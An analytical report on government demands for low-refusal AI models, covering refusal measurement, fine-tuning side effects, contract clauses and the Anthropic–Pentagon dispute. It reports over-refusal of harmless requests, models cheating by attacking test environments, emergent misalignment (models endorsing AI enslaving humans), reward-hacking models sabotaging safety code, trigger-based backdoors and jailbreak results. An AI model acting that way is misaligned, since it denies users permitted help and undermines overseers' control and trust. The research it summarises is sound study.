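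GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. In that pair, the newly trained version was safer on requests with an unclear purpose but slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime. Its helpfulness on malicious requests was more than a point higher on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. AI models graded these answers, but the researchers also had people compare the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the newly trained version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%, and rated the two about equally safe.

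Safe completions replace many flat refusals with partial ones, so a model's supplier could point to fewer refusals while a military customer still lacked an answer. When GPT-5 received the ignition request that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures and offered a checklist for talking to suppliers. Anyone who legitimately needed the figures got less from GPT-5 than from o3. Likewise, the convoy commander who asks about signs of a buried bomb might get sound general advice but not the detail that matters on that road.

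The same method could also produce a more permissive model if the supplier changed the policy that defines a safe answer. For a vetted customer, the policy could allow an assessment of a bomb plot and still forbid instructions for making nerve gas. That would be a much narrower change than teaching the model to stop refusing in general. By contrast, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary where it is and changes only how the model explains itself and what alternatives it offers.

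OpenAI has also been reducing refusals for its ordinary customers. In March 2026, it said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends", and it reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses harmless ones less often than earlier models. The Pentagon's phrase looks less strange next to these announcements, although it doesn't specify unnecessary refusals.

### Models already offered with fewer refusals

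The clearest public precedent is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 and built only for US national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists among their advantages that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can run at the top secret level.

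There is some reason for a public model to treat a document with classification markings cautiously, because the user may have stolen it. On a classified network, almost every document has such markings, so a model that refused to process them would be nearly useless. Claude Gov is therefore an example of a supplier removing refusals for a reason few people would object to. Anthropic doesn't mention loosening restrictions on weapons or targeting, but it lists strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment among the possible uses.

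Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. But a model that refuses less must give different answers to at least some of the tests that involve secret documents. Anthropic's announcement included no refusal rates for Claude Gov, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference is. Although Anthropic openly sold the Pentagon a model with fewer refusals, it kept its usage policy, and it later lost its place there over written bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

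OpenAI restricts access to some of the hacking abilities of its strongest models. People who defend networks can use these abilities to find flaws before attackers do, but attackers can use them too. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the previous generation one level lower, at "High".

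The standard Astra won't even write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, which the post says included the US government. OpenAI then planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

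In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a model out of refusing, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a matching figure for Daybreak Blue, the restricted version. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI notes that the results it shows are for Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. The monitor for misbehaviour by the model stays on for Daybreak Blue, since OpenAI applies it to all outside use of Astra with tools.

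This arrangement lowers refusals in one subject for people whom OpenAI has checked. Access to Daybreak Blue doesn't obviously entitle a defender to help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that it does. The main weakness is that unapproved people may get access. Anthropic had earlier limited a powerful model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, but according to the same blog post, a Discord group reached it by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. The Pentagon's classified networks should be harder to enter, but a model that refuses very little would do little to stop an intruder or a disloyal employee from misusing it.

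OpenAI's offer of custom models for national security is the hardest of these cases to assess, because the company announced it without details about refusals. The *Model Spec* suggests some limits. OpenAI says root rules apply to every instance of its models, and it promises that no deployment should help with mass surveillance, the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, or acts of violence such as war crimes and torture.

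If OpenAI keeps that promise, a Mission Model would still have some limits. But it is unclear whether the promise covers planning a lawful airstrike, because OpenAI's examples of violence are all crimes. The root rules as written would also stop a model from giving the analyst a detailed assessment of the bomb, which is among the first things a national security customer might want from a custom model. OpenAI would probably have to make exceptions to its public rules or accept that its custom models often disappoint customers.

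### Side effects of training a model to refuse less

Training a model to change one behaviour can change others. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then act unexpectedly in new situations. Anyone who fine-tunes a finished model to refuse less, by training it further on chosen examples, has to consider what else it might learn from those examples.

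The best-known warning comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

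Two comparisons in the study make it less likely that training on thousands of examples about bombs and airstrikes would have the same effect as the 6,000 examples of bad code. In one, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The resulting model showed almost no broad misalignment. The first model had probably learned to be an assistant that secretly harms people, while the second had learned to give a teacher what the teacher wanted.

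The researchers also tested models trained to accept harmful requests, which are an even closer comparison to a model with minimal refusals. These models accepted far more harmful requests than the model trained on insecure code, which still refused most of them, but were much less likely to express hostile aims when asked about unrelated things. Refusing requests and expressing hostile aims therefore seem to be largely separate, and training a model to refuse less need not make it hostile.

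Later work found that other data can easily produce the same hostile behaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. As in the first study, the assistant in the training examples was harming the person it was supposed to help. A supplier that trained a military model on good answers from experienced officers would be using very different data.

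Careless data could still cause trouble. If some answers about explosives were wrong in ways that would injure the soldier, the training set would start to resemble those of Turner and colleagues. A supplier would need experts to check the answers, and few people know both the subject and how to prepare training data.

How a task is described during training also affects how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

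For military fine-tuning, this suggests that the training examples should make the authorisation clear. A model trained on lawful tasks from identified officers is less likely to become malicious in general. The supplier would also have to include requests that the model should still decline, such as one from the same officer to track an ex-wife. Otherwise, the model might learn to comply with any request from someone who mentions a rank.

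The model seems more likely to lose refusals that the customer wanted to keep than to become malicious. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even training on harmless, widely used data could weaken a model's refusals somewhat. A model trained to assess bomb plots might also give advice on poisons more freely, although nobody had asked for that. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" would give a supplier little reason to prevent this, because the extra answers would lower the refusal rate further.

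A supplier can look for such changes before delivery and may be able to repair them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified an internal pattern linked to the hostile answers and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic also have far more extensive tests than the academic teams had, and they can compare a custom model with the public model it came from.

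However, such tests have to resemble the customer's work. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. A model trained on military examples could similarly behave well in a laboratory's usual tests but differently when requests contain classification markings and unit names. The supplier's engineers would have to test it on realistic material, ideally on the classified network, and most people who are good at finding such faults don't have the clearance to work on that network.

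A model that works as an agent must sometimes stop when it reaches the limit of what its user authorised, and training that rewards it for never giving up might teach it to work around the obstacle. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refuses more forbidden requests than Sol, but OpenAI changed so much between them that it is impossible to tell from this comparison whether one improvement helped the other. Nobody has published the most relevant experiment for a Mission Model, which would be to train a strong current model to answer vetted military users more freely and measure what else changes.

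## How a refusal rate is measured

A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a model refuses:

refusal rate = requests refused ÷ all requests in the test

A measured refusal rate depends on which requests the testers chose, what they counted as a refusal, who graded the answers and how often they repeated each request. The readable definition of a Mission Model specifies none of these, so "minimal refusal rates" could describe very different models. One OpenAI model has scored 0% on one set of military questions and 94.7% on another.

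### Why the overall rate can mislead

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 requests to three models. The rules in force permit 900 of the requests and prohibit 100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Permitted requests refused | Prohibited requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 95 of 100 | 18.5% |
| B | 9 of 900 (1%) | 60 of 100 | 6.9% |
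| C | 9 of 900 (1%) | 95 of 100 | 10.4% |

Models B and C answer the same number of permitted requests. B has a lower overall refusal rate only because it answers 40 of the prohibited requests, while C answers five. If a contract asks only for the lowest overall rate, the customer should choose B, but a Pentagon official who wants convoy commanders to get answers gains nothing by choosing it over C.

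The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If the tester had sent 500 permitted and 500 prohibited requests, Model C would have refused 480 of them, or 48%, without any change to the model.

It is better to report the two kinds of refusal separately. Some researchers then subtract one from the other to get a single score, called Youden's J:

J = share of prohibited requests refused − share of permitted requests refused

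A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of request equally often scores 0. Model A scores 0.85, B scores 0.59 and C scores 0.94. The score weights both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit the customer, because helping someone make nerve gas is much worse than declining to summarise a maintenance manual.

Real models differ in much the same way. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, sending each one five times. Every task had three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ, and one about a toxin or a germ under special legal controls. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3%. But Kimi refused 91.5% of the harmless requests and Grok only 3%. Grok had the best J of any model, 0.79, and Kimi's was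 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests and 87.7% of the riskiest, for a J of 0.30.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse the riskiest of these requests, because they all had a legitimate research purpose. The researchers, who work for the private company Applied Scientific Intelligence, therefore wrote 15 more requests with no such purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those but only 17% of the riskiest requests in the main test. Even J, the better measure, therefore depends on whose rules the tester uses to decide which requests are prohibited. Gemini's J is 0.13 if the main test's riskiest requests count as prohibited, and 0.92, the second best of all 19 models, if only the extra 15 do.

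### Which requests go into the test

Early safety tests mostly checked whether models refused enough. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often they refuse safe questions. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Removing Llama 2's standing instructions cut its full refusals to 14%, so a tester also has to keep those instructions the same across tests.

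Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 harmless requests that a model rewrote from harmful ones, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Choosing requests because models refuse them raises the refusal rate, which works for comparing models but is little help in estimating how often they refuse in ordinary use.

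The same researchers also tested 32 models on 600 toxic requests. Models that refused more of the toxic requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 shows this trade-off, as OpenAI moved it some way towards Model B over time. An early version refused 57.4% of the hard but harmless requests and a later one refused only 12.7%, but the later version also refused only 62% of the toxic requests.

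*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions covering 44 topics, and also reworded the instructions in 20 ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 30% of the original instructions, 49% when they contained technical terms and 91% when they cited an authority's backing. Military requests are full of technical terms and references to authority, so a test in plain civilian English might give a very inaccurate refusal rate for them.

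The effect can go the other way, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a student competition in defending computer networks. Leading models refused requests with security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They also refused more often when users said they had authority to do the task, perhaps because they treated the claim as a warning sign. A tester can't assume that an officer's stated rank will raise or lower the refusal rate, and has to test the wording that staff will use.

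Among more recent models, refusal rates depend heavily on the subject of the test. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Of the 20 models tested, only four refused any items, and all four were Claude models. But in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures in biology, although that sounds like the riskier subject. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also refused none, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%.

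OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3% of the harmless protein requests that Weidener and colleagues sent it, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 31.5% on requests for computer code. The two tests define refusal differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers disagree about whether a partial or evasive answer is a refusal. Xie and colleagues count an answer as help if it contains substantial content that assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how models behave when told they are being tested, counts a safe alternative as a refusal. GPT-5's "safe completions" could therefore count as help or as refusals, depending on the definition. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) follows XSTest in treating partial refusals as a separate category, and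 adds a test with longer conversations.

A model's refusal rate depends on which responses count as refusals. Across all their models, Weidener and colleagues report a rate of 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if partial answers and non-answers count too. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only partial answers to 64% of the riskiest requests and refused few of them. A supplier who wanted to advertise a low refusal rate would count the partial answers as answers, though a scientist who needed the missing information might consider them refusals.

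*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tells graders to compare an answer with the output the user requested and to ignore whether it was otherwise helpful. This is probably the most useful rule for a military customer. If an officer asks for grid references and gets advice on map reading, graders would not count that as an answer, however good the advice.

Testers also have to decide whether a request that a classifier blocks counts as a refusal. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) looked at 305 refusals on one set of medical questions. In 266 cases the reply was empty, which suggests that a filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. In the other 39, the system blocked the response after the model had produced substantial medical reasoning. On a test about rare diseases, Fable 5 returned only six usable responses, while three other models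 refused nothing.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measured refusals by the model and by the supplier's filter separately, on 61 routine and 46 deliberately dangerous biology tasks. In most of the setups it tested, the filter caused more refusals than the model did. A contract should therefore limit the whole system's refusals and require separate counts for the model and the filters.

### Who grades the answers

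People are the best graders, but they are slow. Röttger and colleagues had two people grade each answer, and the two agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every model. When there are tens of thousands of answers, researchers usually search them for phrases such as "I can't" or have another model grade them.

To compare these methods, Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements and measured how well each method agreed with them. They used Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Searching for phrases scored 0.37, GPT-4o scored 0.79 and small models trained for the job scored just over 0.80. WildGuard, an existing grading model, scored 0.61. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a kappa of 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching on a different set of answers. A grader that works well on one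 test may do badly on another, so the parties to a contract would have to check it against human judgements of their own material.

A grading model can also refuse to grade. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one model declined to judge a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another judged them all. The missing grades were not a random sample, so leaving them out could distort the result. Military answers are especially likely to cause grading problems. When FitzGerald and colleagues had a model grade answers to military questions without first searching for refusal phrases, it often marked complete answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered the grader's own safety training.

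Two grading models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, two graders agreed closely across six languages, with a kappa of 0.88. Native speakers then checked the main grader's labels in the five Indian languages. Their agreement with the grader was high in four but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four requests accounted for most of the disagreements.

### How often to repeat a request

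A model generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small public models 20 times each, varying the temperature and random starting point. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same grade on all 20 attempts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt matched the usual result 92.5% of the time. Some of the variation came from the grading, because the share of Llama's requests with inconsistent grades was 32% under one grading model and 27.3% under another. The models were much smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, and larger ones may be more consistent.

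Overall refusal rates seem to vary less than individual answers. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature of Claude 3 Haiku from 0 to 1, its refusal rate on the hard set of harmless prompts fell only from 96.2% to 95.5%. The total hardly changes when some answers become refusals and some refusals become answers. A purchasing office may care only about the total, but the variation matters to a convoy commander who needs a particular request answered.

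The number of requests limits how small a rate a test can demonstrate. Suppose a model refuses nothing in 300 independent trials. If its true refusal rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, a run of n trials without a refusal gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. To show that a model refuses fewer than one permitted request in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a single refusal. On a service that handles 10,000 permitted requests a day, even a 1% rate would mean 100 refusals daily.

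The same limit applies to refusals that the customer wants to keep. Weidener and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 five times on each of 15 requests that they thought any good model should refuse, and it refused all 75 times. They calculate that the true refusal rate could still be as low as 95.1%. It could be even lower, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the repeats provide less information than 75 different requests would.

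### Measurements on military requests

Two research groups have published refusal rates on military questions, with almost opposite results. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI used the Army veterans' questions. *ARMOR 2025*, by Johns, Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026), used 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the Virginia Tech study.

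| Model | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek R1 refused fewer of the veterans' questions than any other public model in that test, but it had one of the highest refusal rates on the multiple-choice questions. No model refused more than 1.7% of those.

The two groups of researchers chose their questions in opposite ways. Johns and colleagues had Claude, GPT and Gemini models draft questions from official texts, then checked them by hand and removed violent content so that it wouldn't trigger safety filters. One question is what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model only has to pick A, B or C. The veterans' questions need a written answer and often concern violence, terrorism or weapons. Neither group took a random sample of real use, and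 the refusal rate in real use is probably between the rates they measured.

FitzGerald and colleagues also used AI to help make two larger sets of questions. For one, three models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. GPT-5.2 refused 80.5% of these, down from 95.2% of the originals, and DeepSeek R1's rate fell to 8.9%. The models ranked in much the same order, so the variations are useful for comparing models despite the lower rates. For the other set, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,047 questions, some of them impossible to answer. One asks about the defences of "the carrier" without naming a ship. A model is right to reply that it lacks the information, and the researchers sensibly count such replies separately.

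A refusal rate leaves out other ways a model can fail to answer. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% of the veterans' questions, but it also gave vague or evasive replies to 12.8% and returned a few blanks, so it answered only 39.2%. The refusal rate can also change with a model's settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% with step-by-step reasoning off and 83.3% with it on.

EdgeRunner's commercial interest doesn't seem to have biased the results in favour of its own models, one of which refused 33.8% of the veterans' questions and another 96.7%. That interest may have influenced the choice of questions, since high refusal rates for ordinary models help to sell specialised ones. Three grading models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers had not yet checked them against human-labelled answers. The researchers keep the veterans' questions private, though US military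 staff can ask to audit them.

Both tests came out before OpenAI released its GPT-6 models. They also treat every refusal for safety reasons as a mistake, because neither contains requests that a military model should decline. A model that helped with anything, including a massacre, would get a perfect refusal score. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has a better design, though it tests public safety and national security in general. It pairs each of its 1,235 harmful requests with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. A military version could pair a request to plan a lawful strike with a request to plan an unlawful one in nearly the same words.

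### A clause that could be tested

With invented figures, a testable version of the Pentagon's clause might read as follows:

> The delivered system, including its classifiers and standing instructions, shall refuse fewer than 2% of permitted requests and more than 90% of prohibited requests. The Pentagon shall draw 1,000 permitted requests at random from the work of the units that will use the system. Military lawyers and the supplier shall together write 400 prohibited requests. An answer is a refusal if it omits a substantial part of the requested output for safety or policy reasons. Two cleared graders shall judge each answer independently, and a third shall settle disagreements. Both limits must hold with 95% confidence.

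The test would show with 95% confidence that a system's true refusal rate on permitted requests is below 2% only if the system refused at most 12 of the 1,000 permitted requests. Model C from the example would refuse about 10 permitted requests and about 380 of the 400 prohibited ones, so it would probably pass. Model A would fail because it would refuse about 100 permitted requests. Model B would also fail because it would answer about 160 prohibited requests, although it has the lowest overall refusal rate.

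The contract would also have to specify the model's version and settings, and require a new test after each update. In the test by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless protein requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. The Pentagon should keep the test requests secret from the engineers who train the model, who could otherwise train it to pass. If the supplier helps to write the prohibited requests, it would need to use separate staff for that work.

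The prohibited requests would be the hardest part to agree on. A model should be able to recognise them from the text, which rules out cases like the table of phone locations that an analyst has no authority to search. The two sides would also have to decide whether "prohibited" means illegal, contrary to Pentagon policy or contrary to OpenAI's usage policy. Otherwise, a request to rank targets for a lawful strike could go in either the prohibited or the permitted group.

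## Government rules that limit what a supplier's model may refuse

In the first half of 2026, the US government produced three documents that restrict the limits an AI supplier may set: a Pentagon strategy memorandum in January, a draft contract clause in March and a presidential memorandum in June. Only the draft clause mentions refusals, and it doesn't require a supplier to retrain its model.

| Document | Effect on a supplier's usage policy | Effect on refusals the model learned in training |
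|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memorandum, 9 January | Contracts must allow any lawful use | None directly, unless a refusal counts as ideological "tuning" |
| Draft clause, March | The clause overrides the policy | Forbids refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies, but requires no retraining |
| Presidential memorandum, 5 June | Restricts any policy that lets the supplier cut off a system | Unclear, though agencies must choose models whose behaviour they can shape |

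### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January. Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model doesn't behave as people intend.

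Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

This wording restricts what a supplier may write in its policy, not how its model behaves. The model could still decline to rank targets for a lawful strike without putting OpenAI in breach of contract, unless another term required the model to answer. The same is true of the similar clause that OpenAI accepted for the ordinary ChatGPT in February.

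Hegseth also banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". This ban does concern training, but a refusal to rank targets isn't a false statement, so the ban would cover it only if read broadly. The benchmarks for objectivity that Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to create within 90 days might matter more, because he also told the office to make them a main criterion for buying models. If a benchmark counted an unanswered question as a failure, suppliers would have a reason to reduce refusals even without a rule requiring it.

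OpenAI and the government signed the form accepting P00003 on 6 February, four weeks after the memorandum. The CDAO held OpenAI's agreement, and Hegseth had told the same office to bring the Pentagon's AI policies into line with his strategy. A connection is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show one. Hegseth asked for contracts that permit lawful uses, not for "minimal refusal rates", and the Pentagon may have drafted that phrase before he signed the memorandum. His 30-day target would also be harder to meet with a custom model, because OpenAI would have to retrain and retest it after each new public release.

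### A draft clause on refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, went further in March with *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft standard clause for AI contracts. It would let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the draft explicitly does not require retraining the model or changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

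The clause's effect would depend on which safety layer caused the refusal. Suppose an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks how a mutation made a virus more infectious. If the supplier's usage policy forbids the question, the clause overrides the policy. If a standing instruction or a classifier blocks the answer, the supplier can remove the block without changing the model's weights, and would presumably have to. But if the model learned in training to decline such questions, the supplier does not have to change it, and the official still gets no answer.

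In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from CDC staff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency. Under GSA's draft, Anthropic's obligations would have depended on whether the refusals came from a filter or from training, and CDC staff would have had trouble telling which.

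The word "discretionary" leaves another gap. The clause would forbid refusals that the supplier intended, but it would not cover mistaken ones, such as a model declining to explain how to "kill a python process", because no supplier's policy calls for them. Suppliers could also dispute which of their policies are discretionary. A company might argue that its rule against helping with nerve gas follows from criminal law.

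GSA's draft would let agencies test a deployed system at any time, with benchmarks they need not show the supplier, and suspend its use until the supplier fixed any problems. An agency could use these tests to measure refusals on its own work. A supplier would have to tell the government about a change that weakens safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it, but the draft has no matching duty for an update that makes the model refuse more. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, for example, refused more than twice as many harmless protein requests as its predecessor. The agency would have to notice such a difference itself, during the 15 to 30 days in which the supplier should try to offer both versions.

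Contractors that resell other companies' models have particular reason to dislike the draft because it would make them responsible for the model maker's compliance. A refusal they had no power to prevent could put them in breach of contract.

GSA would let the two sides revise that part of the clause for individual orders, so a supplier with a strong bargaining position might escape the ban entirely. They could also go further and agree to have the supplier retrain the model. The government would then own the customised version, and the supplier would need written permission to sell it to anyone else.

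The clause is only a draft, so it binds nobody. Even a final version would not govern the OpenAI agreement that contains the Mission Models, because the CDAO made that agreement itself. But GSA officials evidently saw that a ban on refusals might require retraining, and chose not to demand it. The Pentagon's definition of a Mission Model has no exception for retraining.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

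President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work, and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum does not mention refusals or "any lawful use". Trump's main concern was that a company might switch off or change a system during a conflict.

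Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

These rules most affect the safeguards that a supplier keeps running after delivery. If OpenAI can remotely suspend an analyst's account or make a classifier more sensitive, it can prevent use of the system. But the supplier has no further control over refusals that the model learned before delivery, and the agency can test for them before accepting the model. An update that made the model refuse more would probably count as a material change and need approval.

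A usage policy falls somewhere in between. If the contract lets the supplier end the service when the customer breaks a rule, an agency could reasonably say that the supplier can prevent use. If the supplier can only complain or sue, the rule is harder to fit into Trump's wording.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable", and defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. Of the three documents, this one gives the best support for demanding changes to the model itself. An agency could argue that a model isn't steerable if it keeps declining lawful intelligence work whatever the agency's engineers do. Agencies may also use customised models where ordinary commercial products don't suit the mission. But steerability doesn't mean compliance with every request, because an agency would also need a steerable model if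 it wanted the model to decline searches of Americans' records that lack a warrant number.

Trump repeatedly refers to the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as the people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for what their staff do with AI. The chain gives companies no role in approving or vetoing operations. The memorandum doesn't settle whether a model should decline a plainly unlawful order, although the word "lawful" would make it hard to argue that the model must obey.

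The memorandum bans only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance activities. A supplier's ban on mass domestic surveillance can be broader. For example, if an agency legally bought a large set of Americans' phone locations and wanted a model to trace everyone who visited a certain mosque, the supplier's ban might apply even if no law did. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the promises about civil liberties as "lip service". The criticism has some merit, because the memorandum creates no rights that a citizen could enforce in court.

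As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can waive this requirement for up to a year, but its head must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Refusing one prompt would hardly be a pattern of conduct, but repeatedly adding guardrails over the government's objections might be. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), written for government contractors, predicts that agencies will probably turn the general policies into contract requirements. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the government may have more specific rules that outsiders can't read.

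### What Anthropic wanted and what the Pentagon refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the January memorandum within weeks. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

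Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

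The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting such limits at all. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

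Michael's account of an earlier meeting helps explain the word "veto". He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. If so, the Pentagon had a serious objection, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

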